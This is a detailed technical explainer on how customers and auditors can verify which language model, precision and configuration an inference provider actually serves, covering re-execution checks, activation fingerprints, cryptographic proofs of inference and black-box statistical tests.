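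Token-DiFR missed the temperature change on Qwen3-30B-A3B because honest hardware differed from the checker more than the faulty server did. The faulty server, running at temperature 1.1, matched the checker on 99% of tokens, while an honest A100 matched on 97%. Counting the A100's results as honest made the threshold too high to catch the change. When the provider and checker used the same GPU type, engine and number of GPUs, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this fault.

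The calibration also required deciding which software an honest provider could use. The same model running on Hugging Face's library matched on only 95% of tokens, and its largest deviations were similar to those from a compressed cache. Karvonen and colleagues left this setup out of the main pool, although it used the right weights and settings. Whether that was right can't be decided statistically, because it depends on how much variation the customer will accept.

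Averaging can also hide a rare fault. In one simulated bug, the server chose 1% of tokens at random from the top two candidates. The ordinary average failed to detect this on the pooled Qwen3-30B-A3B data. Setting all but the most extreme scores to zero before averaging gave a perfect AUC with 10,000 tokens. The team recommends running several such detectors at once, but each one added increases the chance that an honest provider fails the check.

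To use this method, the checker needs the weights, the provider's exact sampling code and a way to set the seed. Karvonen and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. At temperature 0, sampling noise has no effect, so customers of open models can use the score without a seed, but a dishonest provider could use the correct model only for such requests. A high score is evidence of a different serving configuration, which may be harmless. When the team tried this on five public services, two of those with high scores were using an older chat template.

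### Why average likelihood is easier to game

Cross-entropy is a simpler score that does not require a shared seed. It is the average of −ln p over the tokens in the answer, where p is the probability that the checker's copy of the approved model gives to each token. If a cheaper model wrote the answer, these probabilities are usually slightly lower, so the average is higher.

A provider that substitutes a cheaper model can cancel the resulting rise in average cross-entropy by lowering the temperature, which makes the model choose likely tokens more often. On Qwen3-8B, the average was 0.38 for honest runs and 0.40 with 4-bit weights. Lowering the temperature to 0.89 brought the 4-bit average down to 0.37, and detectors based on cross-entropy then did little better than chance.

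Token-DiFR's average for the same model rose slightly, from 0.05 to 0.06. With a shared seed, each position has one expected token, and a wrong choice adds to the score whether the token is too likely or too unlikely, so the provider can't make up for an unlikely word in one sentence with a very likely word in the next.

Cross-entropy detected the temperature change that Token-DiFR missed, because a higher temperature directly shifts the average. It also works when the provider won't accept a seed, although it needs about five to ten times as many tokens to detect some faults, including quantization. Cross-entropy also varies with the subject matter, because a list of consecutive numbers is far more predictable than a list of random ones, even if the right model wrote both.

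### Comparing internal values

Matching tokens are weak evidence of how they were computed. A provider can supply more evidence by recording activations, the intermediate values that the model computes for each token. Activations differ slightly between models even when the chosen token is the same.

Sending every activation to the checker would take too much data, since a large model has at least 4,096 of these values per token in each layer. Activation-DiFR compresses them with a random projection. The provider and checker use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix, which turns the activations into a short list of numbers called a fingerprint. The checker processes the answer in one pass, computes its own fingerprint, and measures the distance between the two fingerprints. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so if the activations differ greatly, the fingerprints usually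 do too.

On Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999, and 16 tokens were enough to detect the compressed cache. Both results are far better than Token-DiFR's.

TOPLOC, an earlier method, keeps the 128 largest values from the final layer, with their positions, and encodes them as a polynomial. It makes one 258-byte record for every 32 tokens, according to *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC failed to detect small deviations such as quantization with its single threshold for all models. With a threshold fitted to each case, it detected them but needed more data than Activation-DiFR. When the provider used an A100 and the checker an H200, detecting the compressed cache with an AUC of 0.999 took 32 bytes per token with TOPLOC and 7.25 with Activation-DiFR.

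Neither method can show that the approved model wrote the text. A provider could have a cheap model or a person write the answer, run the approved model over it, and send the resulting activations. The checker would find a perfect match because the approved model did process those words. As expected, Activation-DiFR could not detect a wrong seed or a changed temperature at a 1% false-alarm rate.

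A provider could write the text with a cheap model and fingerprint it with the approved one. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this leaves little reason to cheat, because the provider still has to run the full model. But their own figures suggest that it would still save money, since processing finished text has three to five times the throughput of generating it. If the cheap model costs 10% as much as the approved one, cheating this way would cost roughly 30% to 43% as much as honest service. Using both DiFR methods closes this gap, because Token-DiFR checks the choice of words.

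VeriLLM applies activation checks to a network of computers whose owners don't trust one another. Because most answers are produced honestly, a checker may cheat by approving everything without doing any work. To prevent this, VeriLLM requires each checker to publish a Merkle root of its activations before a random draw selects the positions to reveal. A checker loses a deposit if its revealed values differ from the original server's by more than a set tolerance.

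A small group of checkers can still have a dishonest majority by chance. If a third of a large network is dishonest, a random group of five has a dishonest majority about 21% of the time. VeriLLM proposes letting a rejected server appeal once to a new group, and argues that this is enough if most of the whole network is honest.

They also estimate that checking an answer takes about 1% of the compute needed to generate it, which seems too low. They calculate this figure as the prompt's share of all the tokens, which leaves out the work of processing the answer. Karvonen and colleagues report that checking is three to five times faster than generating, which implies a figure of 20% to 33%. Checking a small random sample of answers would add little compute at either rate.

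### Auditing a model with secret weights

All these checkers need a copy of the weights, which rules out outside checks on most commercial models. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, have the provider do the comparison itself and prove the result:

1. Before the service opens, the provider publishes a hash that commits it to a full-precision version of the model.
2. For every request, the server records the logits behind each choice of token or expert, and returns a hash of this record with the answer.
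3. An auditor sends requests as an ordinary customer, then reveals its identity and demands proof for those answers.
4. The provider runs the full-precision model through the same choices and proves how far its logits were from the recorded ones. The auditor sees only the distances.

When both calculations follow the same choices, a near-tie between two tokens or experts cannot make them diverge. To compare logits, the framework can use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 in one run and 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 in the other, the distance is (0.07 + 0.06 + 0.01)/2 = 0.07.

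The auditor flags an answer if too many of its tokens have large distances. On LLaMA3-70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 for 0.017% of tokens in honest 16-bit service, 1.7% with 8-bit arithmetic, and 11% when the server substituted an 8-billion-parameter model.

Guo and colleagues chose strict thresholds to protect honest providers, allowing at most 1 false alarm per 100,000 answers. These thresholds limit detection. Across the models and question sets, the test flagged 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from 8-bit servers and at least 42% of answers from substituted models. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The team tested only a few thousand answers and saw no false alarms, so it estimated the rate by fitting a statistical model to the most extreme honest results.

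Repeated checks make up for the low detection rate. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests, the test catches 1% of those, and the auditor checks 3,000 answers a day and rejects the provider if at least four are flagged that day. The provider has about a 35% chance of being rejected on any one day and over a 99.99% chance within a month. An honest provider has less than one chance in ten million of being rejected on a given day. But a provider that cheats on only 1% of requests has about a 99% chance of avoiding rejection for the month. The framework is therefore much better at detecting large-scale cost-cutting than a few targeted substitutions, and it works only if the provider can't recognize the auditor's requests.

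Recording the logits reduced throughput by 1% or less. Proving an audited answer took 400 to 900 times as long as generating it, which is practical when audits are rare. Guo and colleagues present the framework as an alternative to trusted hardware, but in their tests they ran the proof step inside an Intel TDX machine. An attack such as DDRop, which can forge TDX measurements, could let a dishonest provider invent the distances. A cryptographic proof would remove this weakness but would require much more computation.

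### Proving a random part of the calculation

A provider can reduce the computation needed for a proof by committing to every step but proving only some of them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the provider publishes a Merkle root of the execution trace, which contains the value of every neuron in the network. The checker picks a random output neuron and asks for its value, the values feeding into it and the weights connecting them. If the inputs are 4, 1 and 1 and the weights are 0.5, −1 and 2, the neuron should receive 2 − 1 + 2 = 3. The checker then picks one of the inputs at random and repeats the test, working back layer by layer to the prompt.

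Testing unconnected neurons would be simpler, but the team found that models differed mostly in their late layers, so a random test in an early layer would often pass even with the wrong model. Testing a complete path also ties the output to the real input.

This takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for earlier cryptographic proofs, but the guarantee is weaker. It relies on the observation that models with very different outputs also have very different internal values. It formally covers only the substitution of a model that behaves substantially differently, so it may not cover mild quantization. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, several natural ways of forging a trace failed, but these tests do not rule out a cleverer forgery. The opened values also reveal some of the weights.

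Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, give a full cryptographic proof for each part they sample. They divided a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks and committed to the values at every boundary. They then proved the first and last chunks, which connect the trace to the prompt and the answer, and three chosen at random from the other 161. The proof took 1,259 seconds to generate and 46 seconds to check.

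If only one of the 161 middle chunks is false, this sample has a 3/161 (1.9%) chance of including it. A 50% chance of detection would require 37 independent audits of the same fault, and a 95% chance would require 160. If the provider ran the wrong weights throughout, nearly every chunk would be false, so a small sample would probably be enough to detect the fault.

The provider must not be able to influence the sample. If the sample depends only on the provider's commitment, the provider can alter the trace slightly and try again until the sample misses the false part. On the small model GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Lim and Yong therefore recommend that the auditor or a public source supply the random number that determines the sample, and only after the provider has registered a single commitment for that request.

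### Proving the whole calculation

A cryptographic proof can also cover the full calculation. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights and expresses the model as a very large set of equations. After answering, it produces a proof that it knows weights and intermediate values that satisfy all the equations for this prompt and answer, and that the weights match the commitment. The checker does not need the weights. A proof that reveals nothing about them beyond this is called a zero-knowledge proof.

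These proof systems work with whole numbers, so the provider has to replace the floating-point model with an integer version that specifies every rounding step. This removes numerical nondeterminism, but the proof applies only to the integer version.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately and links the proofs with a chain of hashes, so many computers can work in parallel. Most of its results for GPT-2 are projections, because the largest complete transformer block Wang measured was one sixth as wide as GPT-2's. Two systems from November 2026, Anthropic's FlashProve (figures from Help Net Security) and the one reported in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), are much faster and handle far larger models.

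| | NanoZK | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, 124 million weights | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Proving speed | About 14 minutes for one pass (projected) | 110 tokens per second on one H100 | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU |
| Proof size | About 83 KB | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | About 6 minutes on one thread (projected) | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 on one | 19 seconds on one CPU core |
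| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

Proof times have fallen rapidly. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model Anthropic used, while FlashProve would take about nine seconds.

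Generating proofs is still slow and expensive for routine use. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model and cost about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. FlashProve's overhead is about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary serving, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and works only with mixture-of-experts models. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a follow-up aimed at commercial services, proves a sample of the matrix multiplications and never reads experts that the model did not use.

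Sable covers the whole reply, including random sampling from a fixed seed and the decision to stop. But it is unsuitable for models whose weights must stay secret, because each proof reveals a little about them. Solberg estimates that an outsider could recover the weights after about 20,000 proofs.

Converting to integers also changes the model. On ordinary text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same top token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions. The differences were often harmless. Integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. But a provider can't expect to serve the fast floating-point model and then prove its answers with the integer one. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's integer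 model at every token. On one set of texts that Solberg cites, FlashProve's top token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions. At that rate, even a 100-token reply would match at every token only about 0.1% of the time.

FlashProve has an optional rule that lets it cover replies containing tokens other than the top-ranked one. The arithmetic in the proof remains exact, but the looser rule gives the provider some freedom to choose tokens.

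| Method | Main assumptions | Cost | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMMACULATE | The provider can't recognize audits and cheats on a large share of requests; the TEE is secure | At most 1% of throughput, plus 400 to 900 times the usual time for each audited answer | Large-scale cheating is unlikely |
| Sampled trace openings | A different model leaves visible errors along random paths | Milliseconds per answer | The provider probably did not use a substantially different model |
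| Full cryptographic proof | The cryptography and the checking program are sound; the provider serves the integer version | About 40 to 95 times ordinary computation | The committed integer model produced the tokens that the proof covers |

### How much difference to accept

Every check short of a full proof needs a threshold, and a dishonest provider can exploit the tolerance this allows. Suppose honest batches score close to zero on Token-DiFR, a 4-bit model averages 0.04, and the checker flags any average above 0.005. A provider could serve one eighth of its tokens from the 4-bit model and stay at the limit. If the checker raises the threshold to 0.02 to allow for several GPU types, the provider could serve half of its tokens from the 4-bit model.

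A stricter threshold reduces this freedom but wrongly flags honest providers more often. When Guo and colleagues varied their thresholds for Qwen3-32B, the share of faulty answers detected rose from 0.44% to 5.1%, while the estimated false-alarm rate rose about 3,000-fold, from 2 in 100 million to 6 in 100,000.

The right false-alarm rate depends on how often the checker runs the test and how common cheating is. At a 1% rate, an auditor who tests an honest provider every hour has an 82% chance of at least one false alarm in a week. The rarer cheating is, the larger the share of alarms that are false. If one batch in 1,000 is faulty and the test catches 99% of faulty batches, only about 9% of flagged batches are faulty at the same 1% false-alarm rate. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, over 80% of flagged batches would be faulty, even if the test caught only 5% of faulty batches.

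An auditor can use a loose test first and a stricter one before accusing a provider. After a flag at the 1% level, the auditor could draw 10,000 new tokens and test again. Random noise would cause two false alarms in a row in about one in 10,000 audits. Retesting does not help an honest provider whose GPU type is missing from the calibration data, because its scores may be too high every time. If the provider can prove which hardware it used, the auditor can calibrate a separate threshold for that GPU. Otherwise, the auditor has to add that GPU's results to the shared calibration data, which may raise the threshold for every provider.

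## What can a customer learn if the provider offers no attestation?

Suppose the hospital uses an open-weight model from a provider that offers no attestation, accepts no sampling seed and records no activations. The hospital receives only text, but it can run its own copy of the model, send the same prompts to the copy and the provider's service, and compare the answers. One pair of answers is weak evidence, because a model that samples its tokens at random can answer the same prompt differently each time. A black-box audit therefore collects many answers from both the copy and the service and tests whether the two sets could have come from the same probability distribution.

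### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the trusted copy gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the same probability for the service. The null hypothesis is that P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt in the test. The auditor rejects it if the two samples differ more than would be expected by chance.

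The distance depends on a function k, also called a kernel but unrelated to GPU kernels, which scores how similar two answers to the same prompt are. The most effective version in the paper counts the positions where both answers have the same token. The distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD = (average k within the trusted sample) + (average k within the service's sample) − 2 × (average k between the samples)

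Suppose the trusted copy answers "patient is improving" and "patient is recovering", while the service answers "she is improving" and "she is recovering". If each word is a token, the two answers from each source match in two positions, and answers from different sources match in 1.5 on average. The distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1. If the two models were identical, the distance would average zero over many samples.

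To judge whether 1 is a large distance, the auditor pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups and computes the distance between the groups, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance at least as large, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis. Four answers are too few for this test, because they can be split into two pairs in only three ways.

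In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia and sampled an average of ten continuations per passage. The test's median power (its chance of detecting a real change) was 77.4% across several kinds of quantization and watermarking. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. When the test compared characters instead of tokens, which is harder, it detected every swap between models from different families, but only 76% of swaps between Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B.

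### A survey of 31 Llama endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints from nine providers, each serving one of four Llama models. Eleven failed, meaning that their answers differed from those of both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of the weights Meta published. With a 1% false-alarm rate, chance would be expected to account for fewer than one of the 11 failures.

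All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed their audits, as did three of Amazon Bedrock's, two of Groq's and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Some differences were large. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo was. Each audit cost less than $1.

Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this, and the team published its code and data, so others can check the result. The survey is also more than two years old, so its pass and fail marks should not guide a choice of provider now.

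### One answer per prompt

A provider might notice a customer who sends the same prompt ten times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids this repetition by sending each prompt to the service once and to a trusted copy of the model 100 times. The auditor scores every answer by how highly the trusted copy ranked its tokens, then finds where the service's score falls among the other 100.

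If the two models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that order. Over many prompts, about 10% of its answers should fall in each tenth. If 30% fall in the least typical tenth, the service is probably running something else.

With 100 queries per audit, the rank test usually detected 4-bit models better than MMD did. Neither method reliably detected 8-bit versions of Gemma-2-9B or Mistral-7B. The rank test was also less sensitive to formatting. MMD flagged one Mistral endpoint in every trial because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, MMD flagged the endpoint in only 21% of trials.

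### What other kinds of evidence miss

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to detect a substitute model, including when the provider tries to hide the substitution.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | A model from another family | 8-bit versions, with 49% to 52% accuracy where guessing gives 50% |
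| Asking the model what it is | Its family and developer | Its size and precision; a system prompt can also supply a false name |
| Benchmark scores | A large loss of ability | Most 8-bit versions, and a substitute that the provider uses only for other questions |
| Model Equality Testing | Complete replacement of some models | 8-bit versions of smaller models, and larger models when 20% of the answers come from an 8-bit version |
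| Log-probabilities | Small changes to the weights | Any change, if the provider withholds them or sends genuine ones only to suspected auditors |

Some services return log-probabilities with the text, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. They were the strongest software-based evidence in the study, although numerical nondeterminism affects them too. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens at each position, while Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock returned none.

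The team also tried comparing text generated without random sampling. Across 100 prompts, no answer from a commercial service exactly matched the local copy's.

Cai and colleagues concluded that TEEs offer the strongest protection against substitution. With Llama-3-8B on one H100 and 64 simultaneous requests, they found that the TEE increased the delay before the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds and reduced throughput by about 3%. NVIDIA published no figures for this delay. The larger obstacle is that a customer cannot turn on attestation if the provider does not offer it.

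### Detecting a substitute that answers one request in ten

A provider can save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. A customer's test can miss this if its threshold is loose enough to accept every honest configuration, including different temperatures and system prompts. Token-DiFR has the same limitation.

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (October 2026) measured how much this matters. They calibrated adapted versions of MMD and the rank test on 16 to 18 legitimate configurations. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, both tests had a detection rate of zero. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, but the drop is too large to ignore.

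Their own method looks for individual answers that the trusted copy finds surprising. It starts from each token's surprisal, s = −ln p, the quantity that cross-entropy averages. Over the tokens of an answer, the score is

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

At each position, H is the expected surprisal and σ² is the variance of the surprisal. For an answer with a total surprisal of 27, an expected total of 15 and variances that sum to 9, z = (27 − 15)/√9 = 4.

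The auditor chooses a single temperature for the whole batch that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. This removes most of the effect of honest settings, which shift all the answers' scores together. A cheaper model's answers are more likely to still score above 3, so the auditor flags the service if the number of answers above 3 exceeds a limit. That limit was between 5 and 8 out of 200 answers, whereas a provider that substitutes 10% of answers would substitute about 20.

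The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. When 10% of answers came from a substitute, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test setting. An audit cost under $0.16 in service charges and took two to eight minutes of GPU time. However, the method had trouble detecting closely related models. When one deployment of Qwen3.6-27B was substituted for Qwen3.8-27B, audits based on ordinary long answers almost always missed it, even when it produced a quarter of the answers. Endpoints with 4-bit weights also passed nearly every audit based on short answers.

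### IRIS and mixed gateways

Many customers reach models through a gateway, a company that forwards requests to other providers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, July 2026) introduces IRIS, an audit for gateways that may mix models. IRIS uses the fact that language models are poor at producing random numbers, and each deviates from randomness in its own way.

1. The auditor asks a trusted endpoint and several possible substitutes for short random strings, such as eight digits or 16 coin flips.
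2. A classifier learns each model's habits, including how often it uses each symbol and how long its runs are.
3. The auditor sets a threshold for calling an answer suspicious, and measures how often the right model (α) and a substitute (q) cross it.
4. These rates determine how many queries the audit needs. The auditor fixes that number before contacting the suspect gateway.
5. The auditor sends the queries and finds the share of suspicious answers, f.

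The estimated share of substituted traffic is

ε = (f − α) / (q − α)

Suppose 5% of the right model's answers and 55% of the substitute's are suspicious. If 16 of 80 answers are suspicious, the estimated share that came from the substitute is ε = (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.55 − 0.05) = 30%.

The main test used real answers from 17 models on OpenRouter, a large gateway. The researchers mixed the answers themselves and sent 80 queries per audit.

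| Share of substituted answers | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of detection | 11% | 30% | 67% | 85% | 96% |

The average false-alarm rate was 1.7%. These figures cover only 218 of the 272 possible pairs of claimed model and substitute. Zhang and colleagues excluded the other 54 because the two models' answers were too similar, often because the models came from the same family. IRIS reliably detected a 30% share for only about half of all 272 pairs. A few pairs had false-alarm rates far above the average, with one as high as 56%. A stricter test lowered the worst rate to 39%, but also lowered the chance of detecting a 30% share to 78%.

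The number of queries needed to detect substitution rises quickly as it becomes rarer. If the substitute often gives answers that the right model almost never gives, detecting substitution in 1% of responses takes about ten times as many queries as detecting it in 10%. If the two models' answers overlap heavily, it takes about 100 times as many.

### Fingerprints from one-word answers

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026), also published in July, used even shorter answers. Asked 30 times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Bruckner gave 165 models ten such tasks, including colours, cities and a coin flip, in four languages, for a total of 40 probes per model. The 326,047 answers cost $34.44 in total.

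For each probe, the auditor compares the service's answers with a trusted endpoint's using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

The sums run over the possible answers. The result is 0 if each answer comes equally often from both models and 1 if the models have no answers in common. The auditor averages this result over the probes and rejects the service if the average is too high.

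Bruckner reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the test rejects the right model as often as it accepts a different one. The rate was 7.3% with all 40 probes, 10.6% with eight (about 120 queries) and 23.3% with one. At 7.3%, an honest service audited weekly would fail almost four times a year.

These rates come from comparing two halves of the same model's answers, collected over the same period. When the reference came from a different provider, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. The method also leaves out models whose hidden reasoning the customer cannot turn off, and a reference goes out of date when the developer updates the model.

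### Finding something to compare with

The rank test and API-TAIL need the model's weights, but IRIS and Bruckner's method need only a trusted endpoint. A customer who buys a closed model through a reseller can therefore use the developer's service as the reference. *KBF* (2026) does this with questions about numbers at the edge of a model's knowledge. Across 16 endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and rejected none of the 16 honest controls.

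Customers have good reason to check resellers for model substitution. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 24 endpoints of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Eleven did not match the advertised model, and another three deviated substantially from it.

A customer who buys directly from the developer of a closed model has no independent reference to compare the service's answers with. The customer could save a set of answers on the first day and test later ones against them, as Gao and colleagues suggest. This can reveal a change, but not whether the service ran the advertised model on the first day.

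### Providers that recognise the test

These audits, like IMMACULATE, can fail if the provider recognises the auditor's requests, and requests for random digits are easy to spot. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple filter that caught all 13 obvious versions and three of four disguised ones. A second filter examined the answers instead, but it failed when the random bits were hidden inside a made-up device log. IRIS could still identify the model from those answers. The researchers accept that a provider could still evade the audit if it can understand a request's purpose regardless of the wording.

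API-TAIL needs only one answer per prompt, so the hospital could score answers to its real requests if it calibrated the limit on similar ones. The provider would then have no separate test traffic to recognise. It could still choose which requests to send to the cheaper model, and Zhu and colleagues did not test their method against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

### What a difference proves

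As with a failed re-execution check, a difference between two distributions does not reveal its cause. Zhang and colleagues compared providers that offered the same open model and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers. Two providers' answers were completely distinguishable even though both advertised 8-bit versions of Mistral Nemo. Bruckner found that 10 of 34 such pairs differed more than some pairs of different models, and treats these results as statistical deviations rather than accusations of fraud.

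*Real Money, Fake Models* warns that passing Model Equality Testing does not certify an endpoint, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. An audit of 200 requests will also usually miss a provider that uses a different model for one request in 1,000.

### Using black-box tests alongside attestation

Black-box tests are useful even when a provider offers attestation. Like re-execution checks, they still work if someone has stolen a signing key. If the provider attests only an expensive confidential version of its service, customers could use that version as a trusted reference for testing the ordinary one, even when the weights are secret. The test questions would have to reach the ordinary service in the same way as other requests.

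No number of test questions can show which model wrote a particular summary of the hospital's notes, or stop the provider from reading the notes. The hospital needs an attested server for both, and that server's attestation report is useful only if the hospital knows which hashes to accept.

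## How can reference values keep up with so many legitimate configurations?

Suppose the hospital's provider uses 4 types of GPU, 3 ways of dividing the model among GPUs, 3 levels of precision, 10 recent releases of the inference engine and 5 driver versions. One model has 4 × 3 × 3 × 10 × 5 = 1,800 legitimate configurations. If the server combines all five settings in one measurement register, each configuration gives a different final value, so the hospital's verifier needs 1,800 reference values. The next engine release adds 180 more.

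If the verifier reads the event log and checks each setting separately, it needs only 4 + 3 + 3 + 10 + 5 = 25 reference values. However, it will then approve all 1,800 combinations, including ones that nobody has tested. Kevin Luu's *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (2026) describes a May 2026 vLLM release that broke the model gpt-oss on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, but only when the engine split the model across several of them. A verifier with separate lists would probably have approved that combination, because it would have checked the release, the GPU type and the layout one by one.

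The lists also go out of date quickly. vLLM's developers merged 1,918 changes in June 2026, about 64 a day, and they publish a new version every two weeks. Each version comes as 11 container images for different hardware and operating systems, which makes about 286 images a year, each with its own hash.

Updates to other projects can also change the engine. Luu recalls tests that passed on Monday and crashed on Wednesday because the build picked up a new version of FlashInfer, the library of GPU routines. The team now pins the version of every package that its tests use. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) estimates how much software AI systems depend on by examining 48 widely used open-source projects. These relied on 11,508 packages, and the whole stack came to about 392 million lines of code, far more than a hospital or an auditor could review.

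### Which differences matter

A verifier could ignore many of these differences if it knew which ones affect the answers.

| Effect on answers | Examples | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| None | Monitoring software, giving each GPU whole layers, some driver updates | Accept after a security review |
| Small numerical differences | GPU type, tensor parallelism, batch size, reuse of cached results | Accept a tested range |
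| Different behaviour | System prompt, chat template, adapters, filters, tools, temperature, heavy quantization | Require exact values |

Monitoring software still needs a review, because a logging program that never changes an answer could copy the hospital's notes.

The same setting can belong in different rows for different models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, reports that 8-bit precision caused almost no loss of quality in tests, but a 4-bit format in the attention layers of the 8-billion-parameter version produced invalid numbers instead of logits. According to *compar:IA* (2026), the French government's model comparison site first served open models without a system prompt, but a model called Chocolatine needed its own to perform comparably.

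A measurement taken at startup usually misses several settings that affect the model's behaviour. The chat template, which arranges the conversation into the format the model expects, is a small file stored beside the weights, so a hash of the weights alone does not cover it. The provider may add the system prompt and sampling settings to each request, and load adapters after startup. Filters often run on other machines. A hash can identify a search tool's program but not the pages it returns, which change from day to day. Some services also save whole answers and reuse them for similar questions without running the attested model.

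### When the right weights are not enough

Kimi K2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and many other companies serve it. Users often reported odd benchmark scores from these services. In April 2026, Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributed a significant share of the problems to wrong sampling settings. The company made its own service enforce the correct settings for the model's reasoning mode, but still found widespread differences between its service and those of other providers.

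Moonshot AI competes with those providers, so it benefits from this finding. However, vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* supports the finding with a test of the official weights. The test sent 4,000 requests, many of which required a tool call (a structured message that triggers an action in other software, such as a search). Moonshot AI's service produced 1,286 valid tool calls, while the same weights on vLLM produced only 218.

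Most of the failures came from the chat template. vLLM left out the marker at the end of the prompt that opens the model's turn. As a security measure, vLLM passes a template only the options that the template's code explicitly declares, and this template had not declared the option that adds the marker. vLLM also converted empty messages into a form that the template could not handle, and its parser discarded tool calls whose identifiers had an unexpected format.

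After Moonshot AI corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. Some remaining errors occurred because the model called tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot AI's service has a component that prevents this, but vLLM had no equivalent. A hash of the weights would have been the same throughout. Adding the template to the hash would not have revealed the original fault either, because the server was using the official template of the time.

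Moonshot AI now publishes a set of tests for other providers, covering sampling settings, images, long answers, tool calls and programming, though the programming test is not open source. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. At that rate, testing all 1,800 configurations of the hospital's model would take about three years on the same servers.

A company that serves its own model can have similar problems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why some of Claude's answers got worse in August and September 2025:

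- **Routing.** From August 5, the system sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer prompts. A routine change to the load balancer on August 29 made this more common, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
- **Configuration.** A faulty setting on Google's TPU chips sometimes gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A few users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
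- **Compilation.** New code for choosing tokens exposed a compiler bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable ones. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

The compiler bug's history shows how a rounding difference can become a serious fault. In 2024, some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit ones, so they could rank different tokens as most probable, and the top token was occasionally dropped. Anthropic added a workaround. When its engineers later fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, they exposed the deeper bug it had masked.

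Attestation probably would not have prevented these three problems. All of them followed Anthropic's own changes, so the company would presumably have approved the new hashes. In the routing case, both groups of servers could have produced valid reports, because the fault was in the load balancer. But inference receipts might have shortened the investigation. Anthropic had trouble connecting complaints to particular changes, and a receipt could have shown which configuration produced each bad answer. The company's usual evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

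### Ways to define an acceptable configuration

Verifiers can use several kinds of rule, and many systems combine them.

| Rule | What the verifier accepts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One exact hash | A single configuration | Every update interrupts the service |
| List of hashes | Any configuration on the list | Someone has to add new entries and remove old ones |
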